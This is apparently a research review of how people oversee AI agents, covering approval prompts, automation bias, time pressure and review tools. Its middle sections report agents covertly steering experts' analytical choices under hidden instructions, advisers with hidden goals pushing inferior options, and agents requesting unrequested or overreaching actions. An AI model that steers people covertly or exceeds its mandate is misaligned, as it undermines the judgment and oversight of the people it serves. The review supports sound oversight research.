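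Overreach also includes actions that aren't dangerous. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed it. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises to 68%. Only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Twelve approved a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet, the closest match to `invoices_old`.

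In Yan's short sessions, having a model filter out the easy requests didn't help people block more overreach, although the theory of limited attention suggests it should. For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participants to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Filtering may not have helped because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

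The remaining 35 participants wrote the permission rules described earlier, most of which were "ask". They blocked a smaller share of overreach than the people who judged every action, by about 20 percentage points. Rules that allowed actions automatically account for little of this difference, because participants were asked about and approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead. They also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

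It isn't clear why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful, although they reported no more control over the assistant than the other groups did. The comparison is also imperfect, because these participants saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. Yan recruited some of them after the random assignment had ended, but the difference in blocking was just as clear without the latecomers.

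### Mistakes that give no sign

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that are harder to see than a clearly dangerous command. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or code with a *silent defect* that passed those checks. The researchers also tracked where participants looked and what they clicked, typed and asked the agent to do.

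Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code but used generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer of `invoices_old` who only repeats the agent's code search is also using a check that cannot reveal anything the search missed.

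In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI also described checking its work more carefully after seeing it fail. One recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. Some had deliberately stopped checking work that didn't matter much, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is therefore unlikely to reveal that they have stopped checking.

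Skill seems to help with errors of this kind, but using it takes time. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less, so an employer who measured only completed work would have favoured the people who checked least.

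### An agent with a secret preference

The experiments so far concern actions or code that someone could call wrong. A catch rate has no meaning for judgment calls. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert working with an agent still makes these decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They used a coin flip to choose which of two reasonable options an agent would favour, then measured how often people's choices matched the coin.

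One experiment involved 50 practitioners of *causal inference*, the statistical methods for working out what a programme or treatment caused. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members. Each participant acted as lead analyst, worked with Claude Code for about an hour and recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

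On the way to the recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusting for other differences between them, or to compare how much each group changed over time
- whether the assessment should cover the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the service
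- whether to give every farm equal weight or to weight farms by how much they produce.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For example, if the service taught farmers to spend less without growing more, yield per unit of cost would rise but yield per hectare would not.

For each participant, separate coin flips set the agent's preference, or *lean*, on these four choices and on the final recommendation. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the lean, and none guessed it.

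On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent leaned towards 86% of the time, compared with the half expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when the agent leaned the other way.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

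The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent leaned towards it (*p* = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. With only one recommendation from each of 50 people, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 35 points. The researchers also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, and found a difference of 23 points, which was also uncertain (*p* = 0.110).

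The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices, since these help determine whether the estimated gain meets the board's requirement. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four analytical leans alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst can therefore resist the agent's advice on the final decision and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice made likely.

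### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

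The analysts may still have been aware of the agent's influence. Someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give that argument when asked for reasons, without saying where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have seen little sign that a coin flip had settled most of the analysis.

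Following the agent's lean wasn't a mistake either, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view may save time by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Analysts who avoided the agent to protect their independence might well have produced worse work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

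### How far the result extends

The study covered one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Agricultural economists might have had firmer views about measuring yield. Still, IT之家 reports that none of four factors (research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI) reliably reduced the effect. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

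Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. Researchers register plans so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The 86% is so far from 50% that the late registration hardly matters for that result. The choice of analysis could change the 17-point effect much more easily, and that effect already misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

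The researchers also told the agent to argue for one side. Ordinary agents have no such instructions, but they still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Ten companies using the same model might therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement. The coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly between the options, but in normal use it would mostly push in one direction.

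People also follow advice when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues with 233 participants. Participants rated options for financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet most participants still called them helpful. The experiment tested advice rather than approval of an agent's actions, and these advisers were designed to mislead. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that the analysts deferred only because the choice between the options made no difference.

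### Noticing a danger and judging independently

Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands because they weren't reading them. The analysts spent an hour on skilled work, discussed it with the agent and could recall what they had decided. Paying more attention might have helped the testers, but it is less likely to have changed the analysts' choices.

A classifier can compensate for a reviewer who misses a dangerous command, but it can't do much about an agent's influence on a judgment call, because neither option is an error. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes won't find this influence. Similarly, technical skill helped people reject invalid solutions in the study by Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, but the analysts' expertise didn't reliably protect them from an agent's influence.

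Approval prompts probably make independent judgment harder, because the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before anything else. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their experiment tested neither. KIberblick recommends that people note which way they lean before they prompt the agent. For the ten-year-old invoices, the company could decide how much a searchable copy is worth before anyone reads the agent's reasons for deleting it.

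## Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

Researchers have tested whether a machine's advice influences people less if they make their own decision before seeing it. Most of these experiments used machines that offer a diagnosis or a prediction rather than agents that ask permission to act. The experiments also compare experts with novices and long deadlines with short ones, but few experiments on agents have made these comparisons so far.

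### Origins in the cockpit

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some participants also had a computer aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid were more likely than the others to miss problems that it failed to announce, and many followed its wrong instructions even though the instruments contradicted them. Psychologists call the first mistake an *omission error* and the second a *commission error*.

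Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed both errors largely to how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well, and so stops checking its output against other evidence. This explanation fits a programmer who answers approval prompts while writing something else.

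Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, though. Romeo and Conti (2025) point out in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments, that the bias also appears when people have only one task. The harder it is to check the machine's output, the more likely people are to trust it without good reason.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who never opens the database's records shows the weak form. A reviewer who remembers the finance team's quarterly script but still approves the deletion shows the strong form, which inattention hardly explains.

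### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

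| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did best, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Part of each gap comes from the help people got from right suggestions, but the table doesn't show how much because it has no results for reading without suggestions. Romeo and Conti report that less experienced readers more often accepted suggestions that overstated the risk, while omission errors were about equally common in all three groups.

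Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings with and without an AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak spots in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The three groups were about equally good at these scans without the AI, so the inexperienced readers' decline was due to the AI's marks rather than the difficulty of the scans. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

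Trainees show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents did as well as before. Inexperience caused some of the early-stage residents' errors; even with correct advice, they chose the right category for only 44% of the malignant cases.

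### Trained doctors with plenty of time

Those readers had an image to judge for themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested written advice from a chatbot, which is closer to an agent's explanation of the action it proposes. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or more than twelve minutes each, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

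Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

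Automation bias can therefore occur even when people aren't rushed and know about AI. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### What 35 experiments have in common

The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review involved 19,774 participants, and healthcare was the most common setting. Trust in the system and task complexity influenced automation bias most. Professional experience protected against it best. Confidence was a less reliable safeguard, since among doctors reading electrocardiograms it predicted accuracy only for specialists.

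People who know a little about AI may use its help less well than people who know nothing about it. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), 9,000 people identified aircraft with an AI's help. Those who knew least about AI were reluctant to use its answers, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it the right amount. A team that has used agents for a few months might well belong to the middle group.

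Disliking a machine's advice doesn't stop people from using it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists and other doctors advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The radiologists rated the AI's advice as poorer but relied on it anyway. A reviewer who sincerely says they never trust the agent may still approve its mistakes.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, mainly accepted advice that matched what they already believed, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. In one study, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more inclined to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. A reviewer who has long thought `invoices_old` was clutter will approve its deletion as readily as one who trusts the agent, but warning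 the first reviewer about the agent's errors won't address the cause.

Romeo and Conti's review can't show how often automation bias occurs at work, because they searched for studies of over-reliance and many of those studies planted errors to provoke it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite an analysis of earlier medical studies, which found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. This effect is much smaller than the fall among Dratsch's radiologists.

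### What a few more seconds can do

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the time available for each decision. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts such as past failures and absences. The workers then judged 36 students while seeing an AI's prediction for each. They had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in this part were right.

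The researchers had reversed a correct prediction for eight students, choosing cases of medium difficulty in which a trained person had good reason to disagree. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on until the time ran out. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the predictions only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit, even though some of those predictions were wrong too. Extra time seems to help people only by letting them use what they already know.

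Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a modified form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to a table that is either in use or unused, it gives the odds that the table is in use as

odds = *E*<sup>α</sup> × *M*<sup>β</sup> × *P*<sup>γ</sup>.

*P* is the odds before seeing any evidence. *E* is how strongly the reviewer's own evidence points towards "in use", and *M* is how strongly the machine's answer points that way. For a perfectly rational reviewer, all three exponents are 1. An anchored reviewer has a β above 1, which gives the machine's answer too much weight.

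Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a table is in use (*P* = 1), then remembers something that triples those odds (*E* = 3). The agent's claim that the table is unused should halve them (*M* = ½). A rational reviewer gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and concludes that the table is probably in use. A reviewer with β = 2 gets 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and concludes that it is probably unused.

### Accuracy and speed against the clock

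Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) let participants choose their own pace in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, whereas participants in the student experiment had to use all of their time. For 20 minutes, 316 online participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying a list of rules to each patient's symptoms. Some saw timers, including one with a recommended but unenforced limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, and the others saw none.

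An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Choosing a valid but inferior medicine earned half a mark.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation |
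|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 66% | 86 | – |
| No AI, timer | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI shown first, no timer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| AI shown first, timer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

People who saw the AI's answer first worked almost twice as fast under the timer and followed far more of its bad recommendations. Yet the timer lowered their score by only 3 points, compared with 15 points for people working without an AI. Relying on the AI worked fairly well under the deadline because most of its recommendations were right and every mistake counted the same. It would work much worse for reviewing sixty deletion requests if one of them would destroy the company's only copy of something.

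### Ten seconds for a pathologist

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts behaved differently under a deadline. In the experiment, 28 people with pathology training estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

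The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), someone who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but their average error was larger with it, at 28 percentage points compared with 19.

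On average, the AI brought people's estimates closer to the truth, with or without the countdown. But estimates crossed from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side 29 times and in the opposite direction 38 times. These numbers are too small to show that the AI did more harm than good to the decisions that matter for testing. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. However, counting reversals leaves out people who were already wrong and took reassurance from the AI's error, a problem that *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines.

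The countdown made people rely on the AI more. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of the same data, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the person's own. They treat this as anchoring, but also explain that moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, so a weight of about half isn't a bias in itself. The increase under the countdown is better evidence of bias, because the AI was no more accurate when people had less time.

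### Does hurry always increase deference?

People sometimes follow a machine less when they are short of time. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for that final decision. Romeo and Conti's review reports this result as the opposite, but Swaroop and colleagues also describe it as less reliance with less time.

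These results are consistent with each other if hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first. They have less time to move away from the machine's answer if they see it first, or to be persuaded out of their own if they have just given it. The pathologists had answered alone two weeks earlier, so in the second round the AI's estimate was probably the first one in their minds. This explanation doesn't fully fit the alien experiment, where people who answered before seeing the advice also followed slightly more bad advice under the timer. They had to rush their initial answers too, so they may have had less faith in them.

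Because an approval prompt puts the agent's answer first, time pressure should make the average reviewer more likely to approve, but it may not affect every reviewer. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into a half that often followed bad recommendations and a half that seldom did. A person's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would belong to in the next ten, with or without a timer. Personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly, if at all. The half that seldom followed bad recommendations did better than either the AI or people working alone, even under the timer, when the other half did not beat the AI.

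Each participant worked either with timers or without them, so the experiment can't show whether a deadline affects everyone a little or a few people a lot. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people worked under both conditions. When the AI's answer came first, they followed bad recommendations 51% of the time without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. A reviewer who learned the job during a busy week may likewise keep approving quickly when the workload drops.

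Anthropic's test with planted commands did not show whether a few testers read every prompt or all of them read a few. If reviewers differ as stably as the puzzle-solvers did, some are consistently more careful than others, and an employer could find them by planting a few requests early on.

### Giving doubtful cases more time

A team with limited hours could hurry through the cases where the machine is probably right and spend longer on the rest. Whether this pays depends on two kinds of success, as Rastogi and colleagues show by splitting the team's accuracy into

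accuracy = P(agree when the AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(disagree when the AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong).

Extra time tends to make people more likely to disagree with a wrong answer, but unless it is spent on the right cases, it may also make them less likely to agree with a correct one.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 479 new participants and 40 students. The AI now had only seven of the ten facts that participants saw. One group had about 18 seconds for every student, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. Two more groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these also saw a label giving the AI's confidence.

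Overall accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 61.0% to 61.9%. People with no AI and 25 seconds per student also scored 61.9%. The extra time and the label did help when the AI's prediction was both low-confidence and wrong. The group given both judged 43.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups that saw the AI's predictions. But people who never saw the predictions got about 62% of these cases right, so wrong predictions still lowered accuracy considerably, even with the extra time and the label.

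The group that got extra time without the label did no better than the others on those cases. It also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions, 84% of the time instead of about 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that slowing people down only on doubtful cases made the AI seem less reliable than it was. An approval tool that delays certain requests should probably explain why.

The method also depends on the machine's confidence being low when it is wrong. The agent requesting to delete `invoices_old` has high confidence about the table, so the method would put its request in the fast queue.

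### Forced pauses and deciding first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. They compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

In an online experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people using the ordinary designs chose its ingredient 64% of the time and the correct one only 8% of the time. People using the three designs that made them think chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the correct one 27% of the time. These three designs worked about equally well.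 People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time.

Across all the questions, however, the pauses brought no clear benefit. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the ordinary designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by almost 5 points. It rose by only 1 point, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. A drop of that size could be due to chance, but if it is real, the pauses made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

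Participants also found the more demanding designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to remove a safeguard that works. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that were fully correct rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

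In the alien experiment with a timer, answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than seeing the AI's answer first. Answering first reduced the share of bad recommendations that people followed from 59% to 44%, but overall scores were similar. In an exploratory analysis, participants who tended to follow bad advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they didn't. More careful participants took longer but gained little.

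Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), included in Romeo and Conti's review, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more likely to be misled by its mistakes.

### Training, warnings and accountability

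Training in the subject seems to protect people from automation bias better than training in AI alone. Kücking and colleagues (2024) asked 210 nurses and doctors to assess wounds with an AI's help. Those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with its false recommendations. Dikmen and Burns (2022) found that people without a background in lending relied less on an AI's wrong loan predictions when the task came with relevant information about the field. A lesson on who uses which tables may help a reviewer of database deletions more than one on how language models work.

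Warnings help if they lead people to check. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people choose job candidates from a dashboard of AI ratings. Participants warned that the system could make mistakes checked its ratings more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the outcome did not significantly change how much they checked.

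Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy for automation bias. One experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a reminder of accountability in a study puts much less pressure on people than having to explain a lost database to an employer. Still, a company shouldn't assume that naming someone as responsible will make them check, particularly if checking is hard.

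A more specific warning has helped doctors somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light is also machine advice, and doctors might follow a mistaken green light as readily as a mistaken diagnosis.

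### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The experience that protects radiologists from following bad suggestions may therefore also lead them to reject some good ones. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both errors.

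In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of cases and let half of them use a language model alongside their usual resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual resources. The doctors with access may have benefited little because they rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

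When a person reviews an agent's actions, rejecting good advice can mean refusing a harmless action or ignoring a checking tool's correct warning. Ignoring the warning can do far more harm. Most of these experiments count all errors equally, so their overall scores are a poor guide to which habit a company should worry about. A design that leaves the average score unchanged but helps reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes, as the forced pauses did, would be worthwhile when those mistakes are serious.

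### Applying the results to approval prompts

People reviewing an agent's decisions are likely to be swayed by an answer they see first, since radiologists, doctors and online volunteers were swayed in quite different tasks. The size of the effect will probably differ, though. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, as were half of the recommendations given to the doctors in Qazi's flawed-advice group. If only 2% of an agent's requests are harmful, its reviewer has much less reason to stay alert. Romeo and Conti report that people trust more accurate systems more and so show more automation bias, which suggests that an agent's rare errors are harder to catch than the frequent ones in these experiments.

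Experience may also protect reviewers less than it protects radiologists. An experienced radiologist can check a wrong suggestion against the mammogram, but an approval prompt often omits the facts that would expose the agent's mistake. An agent's mistaken description also tends to make an action look safer than it is, which can lead the reviewer to miss a problem. Experience did not reduce such omission errors among the radiologists in Dratsch's study.

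Experimenters put a countdown on each case, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting. Reviewers of agents face the same kind of pressure, and they can relieve it by approving faster. A 30-second pause on each of sixty requests would add half an hour, so it makes sense only for the few requests that could do serious damage. The reviewer also needs something to examine during the pause. Buçinca's participants could study the meal while they waited, but a reviewer shown only a deletion command would need the database's records as well.

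## Experiments on tools that help people check AI work

When a reviewer hesitates to approve the deletion of `invoices_old`, a decision-support tool could recommend a decision, explain its recommendation, show the database's access records, list flaws in the agent's reasoning, or argue both for and against the deletion. Researchers have compared most of these forms of help, mainly on tasks such as checking facts and sorting email.

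### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

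People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured results should have used the stronger of the two by itself.

Much depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both results using the same design and an equally accurate AI:

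| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the result depended heavily on how well they could recognise the AI's errors.

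People can lose accuracy by deferring too little to an AI as well as too much. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

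Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

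The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. The explanations may have helped people spot errors, or they may simply have led people to follow a strong AI more often, which would also improve performance. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled separate parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments with explanations or divided tasks may differ from the rest in other ways.

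In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes such gains to drawing out information, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree.

Reviewing an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command seems more like the hotel review task than the bird task, because Anthropic's classifier did far better than its human testers. Many more dangerous commands would have gone through if the testers could have overruled the classifier, but not if either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command.

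### Sorting a queue of suspicious emails

Security analysts have a job much like reviewing an agent's requests. Employees report emails that may be *phishing*, meaning attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Most of the reported emails are harmless, and the analysts have to find the few that aren't. Microsoft makes an AI agent that reads each report and gives a verdict with a short explanation.

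Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent with 167 professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, with pay of up to $85 for speed and accuracy. The analysts worked in three groups:

- 52 had no help and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
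- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The trial's main result was that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their accuracy also improved by up to 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93 on the *F1 score*, which combines the share of malicious emails that analysts catch with the share of their warnings that are correct.

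Every analyst in the trial reviewed all 25 emails. Bono then calculated these figures by supposing that the agent had closed every email it considered harmless, as the real product does, and that analysts had read only the rest. The headline figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, so no harmless emails reach the analysts and they can't raise a false alarm. The lack of false alarms accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The catch rate improved less, from 79% to 88%.

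The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails Bono used, but Microsoft's larger samples suggest that it catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of its warnings are correct. The gain in malicious emails found per minute is smaller with an agent like that, and smaller again when malicious emails are more common:

| | 12% of emails malicious | 20% of emails malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no mistakes | 6.5 times | 4.0 times |
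| Agent is about 80% accurate | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |

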